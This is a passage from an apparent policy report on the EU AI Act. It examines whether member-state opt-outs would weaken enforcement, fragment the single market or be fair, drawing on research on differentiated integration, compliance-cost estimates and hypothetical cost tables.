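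Enforcement also varies for companies that never move. *Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR* found that data protection authorities use different strategies, based partly on a survey of 18 of them. Dimova and colleagues examined archived copies of 11,364 websites with national addresses, such as .dk or .pl, from 30 European countries between 2018 and 2024, and checked whether cookie banners offered a way to refuse tracking.

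Among the sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share with a reject option rose from 2.94 to 30.66 percent. National differences remained large. In September 2024 the share was 61 percent in Denmark, 40 percent in Ireland, 20 percent in Poland and 14 percent in Lithuania. Compliance tended to be higher in countries whose authorities had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42), and it correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62).

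These correlations do not prove that the authorities caused the difference, since a country that cares about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful companies. A manual check showed that the researchers' software found only 53 percent of the banners. But the gap between Denmark and Lithuania is wide for two countries bound by the GDPR. Ireland's above-average result shows that local websites can comply fairly well even when the national authority has a poor reputation for supervising multinationals.

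How far companies comply may depend on how strict they expect the local regulator to be. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU residents in the week after the GDPR took effect. Jia and colleagues cite the researchers' work as evidence that such expectations may affect compliance.

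Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste (2025), in *El papel de la Data Protection Commission de Irlanda*, warn that the AI Act could repeat the weaknesses of the lead-authority system. This seems less likely for high-risk products sold across borders, because any national authority can act against a system on its own market. Similarly, France did not have to wait for Ireland in the cookie case, because it relied on an older electronic privacy law that has no lead authority.

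The warning applies better to third-party checks. A developer can choose among certification bodies in different member states, and a certificate from any of them is valid throughout the EU. A careless body in one country could therefore let unsafe systems into every national market.

An opt-out would not let developers get an easy certificate in X. The rules on certification bodies are in the high-risk chapter, so a state that opted out of the chapter could not authorise any. A developer looking for an easy certificate would have to find it in a state fully bound by the Act.

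### Testing on the exempt state's residents

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer that wants to test hiring software on real applicants outside a regulatory sandbox must meet the conditions in Article 60. An authority must approve the testing plan and, in most cases, the people involved must give informed consent. The test may normally last no more than six months, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

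In X, a developer could avoid these conditions by selling the software unchecked instead of testing it, and would not need an office there to do so. The software could reject real applicants for two years while the developer corrected its mistakes. The developer would then put the improved version through the full checks required in Germany. People in X would have borne the risks of a product that mainly benefited people elsewhere.

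Companies already use small countries for experiments. In October 2017 Facebook moved publishers' posts out of the main news feed in six countries, including Slovakia, an EU member. Slovak news organisations reported a sharp fall in reactions to their posts, and Facebook ended the experiment in March 2018. Nothing suggests that Facebook chose Slovakia for lax rules, but a mistake in a small market does a company less harm than one in Germany or France. An exemption would give companies a legal reason to choose such a market as well.

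Other EU laws would give people in X some protection. The GDPR would limit how developers used their data. A new EU directive on product liability, which states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes developers liable for defective software. It covers harm such as injury, property damage and data loss, so it would not compensate someone for an unfair job rejection.

The results from X might also have limited use elsewhere. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to reflect the setting where people will use the system, so a developer could not rely on applicants in X alone to show that its software worked for applicants in Germany.

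X's government could reduce the risk by exempting only deployers, so developers would still have to complete their checks before selling anything there. Employers in X would then have fewer duties, but residents would not be the first to use software that its developer had never properly tested.

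## Would opt-outs split the single market for AI?

The existing opt-outs barely affect the single market because they change how Danish and Irish police may use AI products, not the requirements the products must meet. A new exemption that only removed rules in one state would also add little cost for companies that sell across the EU. Costs would rise if states replaced the common rules with their own, and small companies would suffer most.

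### Three forms of fragmentation

When countries set different product requirements, a company has to build, test or document the same system in different ways. This is usually the most expensive form of fragmentation, and preventing it was one of the AI Act's main purposes.

When rules on use differ between countries, a company can sell the same product everywhere, but customers in one country are barred from using it or must follow extra steps. The company may lose customers or have to add a setting, but it does not need a second product.

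Even when every country has the same text, enforcement differs if authorities interpret it differently or some do not apply it. A company then has to guess what each authority will accept.

The Danish and Irish exemptions create differences only in how police use AI. A company that sells face-matching software to German police might add a field for recording each approval, which Danish police could leave empty. Denmark and Ireland have about 2.5 percent of the EU's population, and their police forces are a small part of even their domestic AI markets.

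Neither protocol affects enforcement. Denmark was late to name some of its authorities, but so were most states with no opt-out. For most companies, differences between national authorities are a bigger risk than the two protocols.

### What another set of rules costs

A simple example shows why the type of exemption matters. Suppose a company makes recruitment software, and meeting the AI Act's requirements costs it €200,000 however many copies it sells. If a state has different requirements, the company must spend another €100,000 to meet them. The second amount is lower because the company can reuse some of its work.

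In a hypothetical example, a large company expects sales of €100 million across the EU over the product's life, and a small company expects €2 million. Both make a profit of 20 percent of sales before compliance costs. Each state with its own arrangement accounts for 2 percent of each company's sales.

| Arrangement | Sets of rules | Cost of selling in all 27 states | Share of large company's sales | Share of small company's sales |
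| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 states under one rule | 1 | €200,000 | 0.2% | 10% |
| One small state with no rule | 1 | €200,000 | 0.2% | 10% |
| One small state with its own different rule | 2 | €300,000 | 0.3% | 15% |
| Five states with five different rules | 6 | €700,000 | 0.7% | 35% |

The state with no rule adds no cost, because companies can sell their existing product there. The state with its own rule adds €100,000, even if that rule is easier to meet than the AI Act. An exporter's added cost therefore depends on whether the state accepts the common product.

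The table assumes that both companies sell everywhere, but a company would normally skip a state where the extra cost exceeded its profit. It would enter only if:

*profit margin × the state's share of sales × total sales > extra cost*

For the large company, the left side is 0.2 × 0.02 × €100 million, or €400,000, so it pays the €100,000 and enters. For the small company, it is €8,000, so it stays out. A company needs total sales of €25 million to break even on entering.

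If five states have their own rules, the large company's profit after compliance costs falls from €19.8 million to €19.3 million, or about 2.5 percent. The small company stops selling in all five states and loses a tenth of its sales, and its profit falls from €200,000 to €160,000, or 20 percent. Its withdrawal leaves customers in those states with one fewer supplier and the large company with one fewer competitor.

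The model overestimates the cost when national rules are compatible. If five states required more testing for bias than the AI Act does, a company could meet the most demanding standard and sell one product everywhere. It could not do so if one state required the software to delete applicants' data after 30 days and another required it to keep the data for a year.

The model also leaves out some effects of a laxer exemption. Local companies that sell only in the exempt state save the whole €200,000, so they can undercut companies that built their product for the EU market. That distorts competition, although it does not force anyone to make a second product. The exempt state might also pass its own law after a scandal, and exporters would then face a second set of rules.

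### Estimates of compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs for high-risk systems come from a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared for the Commission. The researchers imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They divided the proposed legal requirements into tasks and multiplied the estimated time for each by a wage rate. They estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000, or 17 percent of the development cost, for a company that did none of this work already.

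They estimated separately that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These costs apply to the whole company, so they weigh most heavily on a company with a single product.

The Commission's impact assessment gave lower estimates for a system of the same price, at €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

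The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, used the same research to calculate in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. CEPS researchers replied that this misread their work. They said the 17 percent figure was a maximum for companies that met none of the requirements, many companies already had a quality management system, and most AI systems would not be high-risk.

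The CEPS researchers' objections are convincing, but their figures are also weak evidence of what companies will pay. The figures are for a hypothetical system under a draft law that Parliament and the Council later changed. The technical standards, which will determine much of the compliance work, did not exist at the time. The high-risk rules still do not apply, so nobody can yet compare the estimates with actual spending.

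All these figures estimate the cost of the AI Act itself. The cost of an opt-out depends on how much a *second* set of rules would add, and there appears to be no reliable estimate of that. The €100,000 in the model is therefore an assumption, though fixed costs hurt small companies more whatever the amount.

### What companies told researchers

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides some evidence of what companies worry about. It draws on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The interviewees included civil society groups as well as companies. The researchers chose them for variety, so their answers cannot show how common a view is.

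The German software company SAP gave the clearest support for a single law. Its representative said it was "easier for us to comply with one act than 27" and contrasted the EU with the United States, where each state is considering its own AI rules. SAP has an interest in uniform rules because it sells in many countries, but it also has more lawyers than most companies to deal with differing national rules.

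Smaller companies described the fixed costs in the model. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana, said a start-up making a high-risk device needs a regulatory officer as well as a chief technology officer from the first day. Other interviewees said customers prefer large suppliers because they assume those suppliers comply. If so, extra national rules would hurt small companies both by raising their costs and by making buyers more cautious.

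Some of the strongest complaints were about overlap with existing rules more than differences between states. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with risk management rules that German banks already follow. Tiplu, which makes medical software, wanted its existing inspectors to add the AI requirements to their checklist instead of starting a separate assessment. Another country's opt-out would not reduce the duplication either company faces at home.

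One legal technology company mentioned adapting its AI model for each jurisdiction, which it has to do because contract law differs between countries such as Germany and France. The AI Act was not meant to remove that kind of fragmentation, which may cost more for some products than a difference in AI rules would.

Several interviewees worried about enforcement. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment company Empion said that businesses that prepared for the Act were at a disadvantage because others were ignoring it while no authorities existed to enforce it. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, expected authorities to be lenient at first because they would lack staff. These comments predate the postponement of the high-risk rules.

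### Estimates of trade barriers inside the EU

Politicians arguing against fragmentation often cite much larger numbers. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to tariffs of 44 percent on manufactured goods and 110 percent on services. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of a report on EU competitiveness, popularized similar figures. In November 2025 Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited ECB estimates of about 65 percent for goods and 100 percent for services.

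No EU country charges such tariffs on another. Economists compare how much countries buy from each other with how much they buy from their own producers, then calculate what tariff would explain the difference.

The main criticism of this method is that laws are only one reason why people buy local products. Germans may prefer German bread, and a Portuguese company may want an accountant who speaks Portuguese. The method counts much of this preference as a barrier. When the IMF applied the same approach to the United States, it found a barrier of about 15 percent on goods traded between states, even though they share a currency, a main language and a federal government. The result also depends on how strongly economists assume buyers react to prices, which helps explain why estimates for the same market can differ by 20 percentage points.

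A more useful figure is Lagarde's estimate that the equivalent tariff would fall by about 8 percentage points for goods and 9 for services if every EU country reduced its barriers to the Dutch level. That is a large gain, but far smaller than one would expect from the headline numbers.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of AI rules, so they cannot show what an opt-out from the AI Act would cost. They suggest that services are harder to sell across borders than goods, and many companies sell AI as an online service.

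### The dispute over industrial AI

The main dispute over exemptions in 2026 was about sectors. Under the original Act, AI in machines, toys, lifts and medical devices had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law for its sector. For cars and aircraft, the Act left almost everything to the sector laws, which the EU would update with similar requirements.

During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, Germany wanted to move industrial AI into the sector laws too. Ten member states opposed this.

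Supporters could cite complaints like Tiplu's about having to prove the same thing twice. Hacker and colleagues also recommended giving sector laws a larger role. One objection was that each sector might develop its own version of the requirements, and a supplier to several industries would then lose the benefit of a common law.

Carmakers' experience suggests that sector laws would not remove all uncertainty. Cars were already on the separate track, but BMW told the researchers that it did not know when the AI requirements would enter the vehicle approval rules. It was also unsure whether the EU would adapt the requirements to cars or copy them unchanged.

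The final text was a compromise. According to EUbusiness, it exempts machinery from the direct application of the AI Act, but the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the EU's machinery law. Medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft stay under the Act. Where their sector laws contain similar AI requirements, the Commission can limit the Act's application through implementing acts, which are detailed rules for applying a law. The Commission must also publish guidance on how companies in these sectors can comply at the lowest cost.

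Germany therefore got what it wanted for machinery, one of its largest export industries, while its opponents kept the Act in place for the other products unless the Commission finds an overlap. How much it saves machine makers will depend on the requirements the Commission writes. The change may also reduce protection, because machinery law is about health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects other fundamental rights.

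### Exempting a sector or a state

An exemption for a sector applies in every member state. A company that makes packaging machines in Bologna will follow the same AI requirements whether it sells in Italy, Poland or Denmark, so the exemption creates no new legal border between them.

The amended Act divides the market by product. Suppose a company makes a camera system that recognises people and sells it to manufacturers of factory robots, lifts and hospital equipment. Under the original Act, it could design the system around one set of AI requirements. It may now have to follow machinery law for the robots, the AI Act for the lifts and an adjusted version of the Act for the hospital equipment. In the model, its costs would depend on how many sectors it supplied instead of how many countries it sold in.

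An exemption for one state has the opposite effect. The camera company could follow one set of rules in most of the EU, but would have to check what applied in the exempt state. It could sell its usual products there if that state had no rules of its own, but might need a second version of every product if the state's rules were different.

A sector exemption gives all machine makers the same relief, wherever they are based. An exemption for one state is harder to justify to other governments because it gives a competitive advantage to companies that sell mainly there.

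Sector laws can still reintroduce national differences. The EU's laws on lifts and watercraft are directives, so national versions can differ. Machinery will avoid this problem because a regulation will replace its directive on 20 January 2027, according to an official assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

Hacker and colleagues also propose a separate EU law on AI in employment under Article 153 TFEU, which allows the EU to set minimum standards that states may exceed. Such a law could suit workplaces better than the AI Act, but employers would probably face more variation between countries.

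### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). An EU regulation binds them only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement. Norway and Iceland must then also make it part of their national law.

The AI Act is marked as relevant to the EEA, and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are all expected to apply it. It had not been added to the EEA Agreement when the first bans took effect in the EU in February 2025, and it is uncertain whether the EEA Joint Committee has added it since. Norway's government published a draft AI law in June 2025 and hoped to bring it into force in late summer 2026. The delay in adding the Act to the agreement makes little difference to high-risk systems before December 2027.

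A gap would matter more after that date. A Norwegian company selling recruitment software in Sweden must follow the AI Act because the Act covers systems sold in the EU, wherever the provider is based. But until the Act is part of the EEA Agreement, Norway counts as a third country, so the company would need an authorised representative in the EU and an importer would have to check its product. Both requirements would end once the Act applied in Norway.

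Staying outside the Act would thus give Norwegian exporters extra paperwork without relieving them of its requirements. Exporters in the hypothetical State X would be in the same position if its protocol treated it as a third country. Treating X this way would protect job applicants in Germany but create a trade barrier for X's software companies.

Important EU laws have usually taken effect in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the three non-EU countries in the EEA, soon after they did in the EU. The GDPR, for example, began to apply in the EU in May 2018 and in those three countries that July. The three countries also have a reason not to refuse a law. If they and the EU cannot agree on adding it to the EEA Agreement, the affected part of the agreement can be suspended, and a country could lose some of its access to the single market.

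### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland is in the reverse position of a member state with an opt-out. It left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it still follows many EU laws on goods. This arrangement, known as the Windsor Framework, avoids checks at the land border with Ireland.

The AI Act did not apply automatically in Northern Ireland because it was a new law and not listed in the Windsor Framework. The Commission wanted it to apply in full so that goods could continue to move freely, according to MLex's *Would UK's AI approach be at risk*. The UK and the EU finished discussing the Act's implications in May 2026, according to the UK Government's *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026).

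On 10 November the EU and the UK adopted a decision on artificial intelligence, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026) adds a new EU law, evidently the AI Act, to the framework's list. The EU and the UK postponed a similar decision on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

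The framework mainly concerns goods, so the effect should be clearest for AI built into physical products. It is less clear how far the Act will reach software that a company supplies only as an online service.

Before the decision, *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, in Irish Legal News, reported the view that adding the Act was "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary from a commercial standpoint". This is fair for a Belfast company that already sells in Dublin and would have had to comply anyway, but less accurate for companies that sell only within the UK.

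Suppose a company in Leeds makes an AI system that reads X-rays. If it already sells the system in Ireland, it can supply the same version to hospitals in Belfast at no extra compliance cost. If it sells only in the UK, then once the high-risk requirements applied, it would have to meet an additional set of rules to sell in Northern Ireland, which has about 3 percent of its potential patients. Like the small company in the model, it might decide not to sell there.

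EU machinery law was already on the list of EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland, so the article of the Digital Omnibus that amends it would apply there unless the UK government objected by 24 September. The government could object only under certain conditions, including a request from 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly from at least two parties. According to the Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a committee asked businesses and the public about the change and received no responses to its survey. It concluded that the amendment was neither significantly different from the existing law nor likely to have a significant lasting effect on everyday life.

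If the UK had blocked the amendment, the older version of the machinery law would have remained in force in Northern Ireland, and manufacturers would have faced different versions in Belfast and Dublin. The same could happen with later amendments to the AI Act, now that the Act is on the list. A territory that starts with the common rules can therefore end up with different ones just by not accepting an update.

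## Do opt-outs spread and last, and are they fair?

Most opt-outs were temporary and have ended. The lasting ones mostly concern matters close to national sovereignty, and a few states hold many of them. They tend to grow within the policy field where they began, and there is less evidence that they spread to other states. Whether an opt-out is fair depends largely on who would suffer if it went wrong and whether they can vote in the exempt state. By that test, a state has a better case for deciding how its own police use AI than for releasing developers from safety duties that protect people across Europe.

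### How many opt-outs exist

Political scientists use the term *differentiated integration* for EU rules that bind only some member states. Frank Schimmelfennig and Thomas Winzen helped build the main datasets, and EU-funded projects have extended the research. InDivEU, based at the European University Institute, tracked opt-outs across time, states and policy areas. EU3D, led from the University of Oslo, studied whether such arrangements let some states dominate others.

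The first dataset, EUDIFF1, covers the treaties. Researchers count one opt-out for each continuous period in which a state is legally outside a policy, or outside at least one relevant treaty article. Denmark's exemption from the euro therefore counts once, although it affects many articles. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023) used these data in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union* and found 61 active opt-outs in early 2023, the fewest since the EU's eastern enlargement of 2004 and 2007. The number had fallen partly because the UK, which held a seventh of the total, left the EU, and partly because Croatia joined the euro and the Schengen area. It has probably fallen slightly further since, because Bulgaria and Romania have fully joined Schengen and Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026.

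The second dataset, EUDIFF2, covers legislation. Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues (2017) found in *Opting out from European Union legislation* that 752 of the 4,456 legislative acts adopted from 1958 to 2012 (17 percent) exempted at least one state from some part of the act. Only 2,052 of 58,439 articles (3.5 percent) contained such an exemption, so an exemption usually covers a small part of a law. Another 17 percent of the acts contained only potential exemptions, which a state must take a further step to use. The Danish and Irish exemptions from the AI Act's police rules would probably count as actual exemptions, while the option in Article 5(5) on live identification is closer to a potential one.

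Both datasets give every exemption the same weight, though Duttle and colleagues point out that staying out of the euro may matter far more than a special rule on labelling waste for transport. The datasets also include only formal exemptions, so a state that simply fails to enforce a law does not appear.

Britain and Denmark gained five or more new legislative exemptions a year on average, while Belgium and the Netherlands gained fewer than two. New exemptions peaked in 1990, when German reunification suddenly brought East Germany into the EU. Germany received 98, most of which expired after five years.

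### Temporary and lasting opt-outs

Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2014), in *Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union*, distinguish two reasons for treaty opt-outs.

**Instrumental** opt-outs usually accompany enlargement. They give a new member time to meet expensive standards, or let existing members delay some of its rights, such as free movement for its workers.

Constitutional opt-outs usually come from treaty changes. A state obtains one because it objects in principle to giving the EU power over a sensitive matter such as its currency, borders or police.

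The two kinds of opt-out differ greatly in how long they last. Schimmelfennig and Tekin report that nearly 90 percent of the opt-outs that arose from enlargement had expired by early 2023. More than 40 percent of those that states obtained when the EU gained powers in sensitive fields were still active. Some of the others ended only because the UK left the EU, not because a government accepted the rules.

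A new AI opt-out could be instrumental or constitutional. If a government asked for two more years because it had too few inspectors, the opt-out would be instrumental and would probably expire on schedule. The existing Danish and Irish exemptions are constitutional because they come from objections to EU control over justice and policing.

A permanent release from the duties on high-risk systems or general-purpose models would be more unusual. The government would be making a sovereignty objection to product regulation, where Duttle and colleagues found almost no treaty opt-outs. States have obtained exemptions from regulatory laws, increasingly since the 2000s, but through the legislation itself and often because their administrations differ. Past experience is therefore a poor guide to how long such an AI opt-out would last.

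### Does one opt-out lead to another?

The share of new EU legislative acts that exempt some state did not rise steadily from 1960 to 2012. It stayed mostly between 10 and 25 percent, with peaks in 1973 and 1990. Treaty opt-outs, however, became more common after 1990. *Grand Theories, Differentiated Integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2019) analyzes treaty-making between 1992 and 2016 and finds that existing opt-outs were one cause of new ones, along with differences in wealth and national identity. The effect of existing opt-outs is hard to isolate, because voters' distrust of the EU may lead a state to seek several exemptions.

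*Cascading opt-outs?* (2023) looks more closely at how this happens by comparing two crises in fields where some states already had opt-outs. During the euro crisis, governments adopted new treaties, and opt-outs increased more than they otherwise would have. During the migration crisis, governments failed to agree on a thorough reform of the asylum system, and the number of opt-outs stayed stable. Schimmelfennig and Winzen conclude that a crisis alone is unlikely to create more opt-outs, but new treaties and laws tend to reproduce and extend existing ones.

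The AI Act fits this pattern. Negotiators did not have facial recognition in mind when they agreed the Danish exemption in 1992, but when the EU regulated police AI in 2024, the protocols created new exemptions without a new political bargain. They could also create exemptions from future EU laws on police use of AI if those laws have a similar legal basis.

The evidence that one state's opt-out leads others to obtain the same is weaker. When EU leaders agreed Denmark's terms in 1992, they specified that the terms applied to no other current or future member. No other state has obtained the whole package, but Ireland followed the UK on borders, Poland copied the British protocol on the Charter, and the Czech Republic later asked to join that protocol. An exemption can therefore attract requests, but other governments can refuse them.

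Opt-outs might also change what voters want. Malang and Schraff, two political scientists, describe a theory in which debate over opt-outs makes Europe a more divisive issue, so that each exemption creates demand for another. Danish experience is mixed, since voters refused to loosen the justice opt-out in 2015 but gave up the defence one in 2022.

### The Edinburgh deal

The best historical argument for opt-outs is that they can rescue an agreement. All 12 member states had to ratify the Maastricht Treaty before it could take effect, so the 50.7 percent of Danish voters who rejected it in 1992 could stop the other 11 from creating a common currency.

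At Edinburgh, EU leaders put Denmark's special terms in a separate decision and left the treaty unchanged, so the other states did not have to ratify it again. After 56.7 percent of Danish voters approved the treaty in the second referendum, the other states could go ahead with monetary union. Denmark stayed in the EU without adopting policies its voters had rejected.

One of the four Danish exemptions, on EU citizenship, soon lost its purpose. Danish voters had worried that EU citizenship might replace their own, but in 1997 the Treaty of Amsterdam made clear that it would not replace national citizenship in any member state. One country's objection can therefore lead to a better rule for all of them.

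This argument is weaker for the AI Act. No single state could veto the Act, and all 27 endorsed the text in February 2024. The Act is already in force, so a government that wanted to leave now could not threaten to block it. A group of states large enough to block a future amendment could still bargain for an option, but that would not require a permanent exemption for one country.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

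A more recent bargain produced the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU, and the convention is a treaty between countries with very different laws. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this setting affected how the convention covers public authorities and private companies.

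Under Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party has to declare its choice and can change it later.

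The choice is not a complete exemption, because a party's measures must be consistent with the convention's purpose and may not limit its existing international human rights obligations. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law.

This flexibility probably made it easier for countries outside Europe to sign. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists Canada, Japan and Israel among the signatories. But a country's signature reveals little about what its companies must do. Two parties could both comply even if one imposed detailed duties on AI developers and the other relied on much looser measures.

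The EU planned to take the stricter approach and apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act, according to a draft declaration in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

If the final declaration follows the draft, other governments will have another reason to resist a broad AI opt-out. If a protocol exempted companies in one member state from the Act, the EU could no longer rely on the Act to meet its commitment there. It could use other laws or change its declaration, but either would weaken its claim to apply one standard throughout its territory.

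### Different preferences and experiments

Voters in different countries may reasonably want different rules. Some may accept facial recognition to find violent criminals, while others remember living under a secret police force and want it banned. A single EU rule will leave one group dissatisfied. An opt-out lets each country choose its own rule, provided the consequences stay mostly within its borders.

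Different rules can also produce useful evidence. If Denmark allowed live facial recognition with fewer restrictions than Sweden, researchers could compare arrests, wrongful stops and public trust in the two countries. However, they could learn little unless both police forces recorded how they used the technology. Denmark and Ireland have the most freedom to experiment, but they are generally exempt from the AI Act's reporting rules for live searches.

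A better-designed exemption would require public reporting and would expire unless the legislators renewed it. It would suit a government that wanted to test a policy, but probably not one that objected to EU control on principle.

### Unequal rights and lost influence

Opt-outs can make a person's rights depend on which side of a border they are on. From December 2027, the AI Act will generally require approval for a facial search of recordings in Malmö but not in Copenhagen, a short train ride away. Danish citizens can vote for a party that promises to require approval, but a Swede who lives in Copenhagen cannot vote in Danish parliamentary elections.

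Supporters of opt-outs can reply that EU countries already protect many rights differently, and that data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit what Danish police may do. Residents therefore keep some protection under an opt-out, but this is less reassuring for the people police search for most often. They may be a small minority, and most voters may care more about catching criminals than about mistakes that rarely affect them.

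An exempt state can also lose influence. Denmark has no vote on most EU justice measures, although Danish police may later need to cooperate under them. *Attitudes of national decision-makers towards differentiated integration in the European Union* (Telle, Badulescu and Fernandes, 2022) looked for signs that governments worry about losing influence. Researchers for all 27 member states examined government programmes, leaders' speeches and parliamentary debates, and rated attitudes on a five-point scale.

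On average, governments viewed both temporary and permanent differentiation slightly negatively. Countries with voluntary opt-outs were not clearly more positive, because wanting to avoid a particular policy often conflicted with wanting to keep influence in the EU. The documents mentioned the subject so rarely that the study gave each country one score for the whole period, which hides differences between successive governments. InDivEU's *Fact sheets* (2021) similarly report that governments tend to see differentiation as a practical tool or a "second best".

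The AI Act creates almost the opposite problem. Denmark and Ireland kept their votes on the police rules, so their ministers could support strict limits on German police without having to explain those limits to their own police.

### How Denmark ended its defence opt-out

Denmark belonged to NATO, but its defence opt-out barred it from EU military operations, so it withdrew its soldiers from Bosnia when the EU took over NATO's mission there in 2004. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the political debate, and 66.9 percent of Danish voters chose to end the opt-out on 1 June 2022. According to Schimmelfennig and Tekin, it was the first Danish opt-out to end by referendum.

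The vote shows that a long-standing opt-out can end, but this one lasted nearly 30 years, and it took a major war in Europe to end it. A government should not assume that voters will soon reconsider an AI exemption.

Exempt states can also return to a policy without giving up their formal opt-out, as Denmark partly did through its agreement with Europol. Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati (2022) argue in *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics?* that exempt states often have strong practical and political reasons to return, and that the other states have good reasons to help them.

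Those reasons may be weaker for AI rules. Danish police would have lost access to shared information if Denmark had left Europol, but they lose little by staying outside the limits on facial recognition, because those limits restrict what police can do. Pressure to accept the limits would have to come from citizens, courts or foreign police forces that demanded the same safeguards before cooperating.

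### People without a vote

Fairness also depends on how an opt-out affects other countries. Telle and colleagues draw on the political theorists Richard Bellamy and Sandra Kröger, who judge differentiated integration by whether it helps the EU provide common policies efficiently and whether it protects the ability of states and citizens to govern themselves.

Critics of differentiated integration often worry about countries that other member states keep out of a policy. Romania and Bulgaria, for example, spent years outside Schengen against their wishes, even after EU assessments found them technically ready. Researchers call it domination when participating states harm an excluded state that had no say in their decisions.

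If a member state chose to opt out of EU AI rules, people in the other 26 states might suffer the consequences. They could not vote out the government responsible, and their own governments might have little power to protect them.

### A ban on a police practice

Suppose State X, with 2 percent of the EU's population, wants an exemption from the ban on live facial recognition. Most of the benefits and harms would occur in X. If the system led police to stop innocent people in X's railway stations, many of them could challenge the stops in X's courts and vote for a different government.

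This gives X a reasonable claim to decide for itself. Policing is one of a state's main functions, and X's choice would not prevent its neighbours from keeping the ban. Companies elsewhere would also have little reason to demand the same exemption, because X's police do not compete with them.

The claim has limits, because a majority should not be able to remove a minority's basic protection. X should still have to justify searches, correct errors and give people a way to challenge them. The exemption would also be harder to defend if X searched footage for foreign police, because people abroad would then bear some of the consequences.

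### Safety duties for advanced models

Now suppose X wants to exempt its developers from the safety duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. If a developer in X then failed to secure its model, thieves could steal it and use it to attack hospitals in Germany, even if the model were barred from the German market.

An invented example shows why X might still want the exemption. X's developers would save €10 million a year, but weaker safeguards would raise the expected damage across the EU by €100 million. If the damage fell evenly across the EU's population, X's residents would bear €2 million of it. X would gain €8 million overall, while people in the other 26 states would lose €98 million.

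| Exemption in State X | Gain to X | Harm within X | Harm to the other 26 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model safety duties | €10 million | €2 million | €98 million |
| Same harm, but entirely local | €10 million | €100 million | €0 |

In the second case, X's government would have a good reason to keep the rule, because removing it would hurt its own voters. In the first case, a government that faithfully served its voters could still choose the exemption. Nobody can estimate the real amounts with much confidence, but the problem arises whenever a state receives most of the savings and little of the harm.

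The other arguments for opt-outs are weak here too. A failed trial could harm people who never agreed to it, and developers elsewhere would have a commercial reason to ask for the same relief.

A uniform EU rule offers only partial protection, because a model made in the United States or China might cause the same damage. But this is not a reason for people in Germany to accept an additional risk from X. X would have a better case for exempting its developers from duties with fewer effects abroad, such as some paperwork, if they still had to test and secure their models and report serious incidents.
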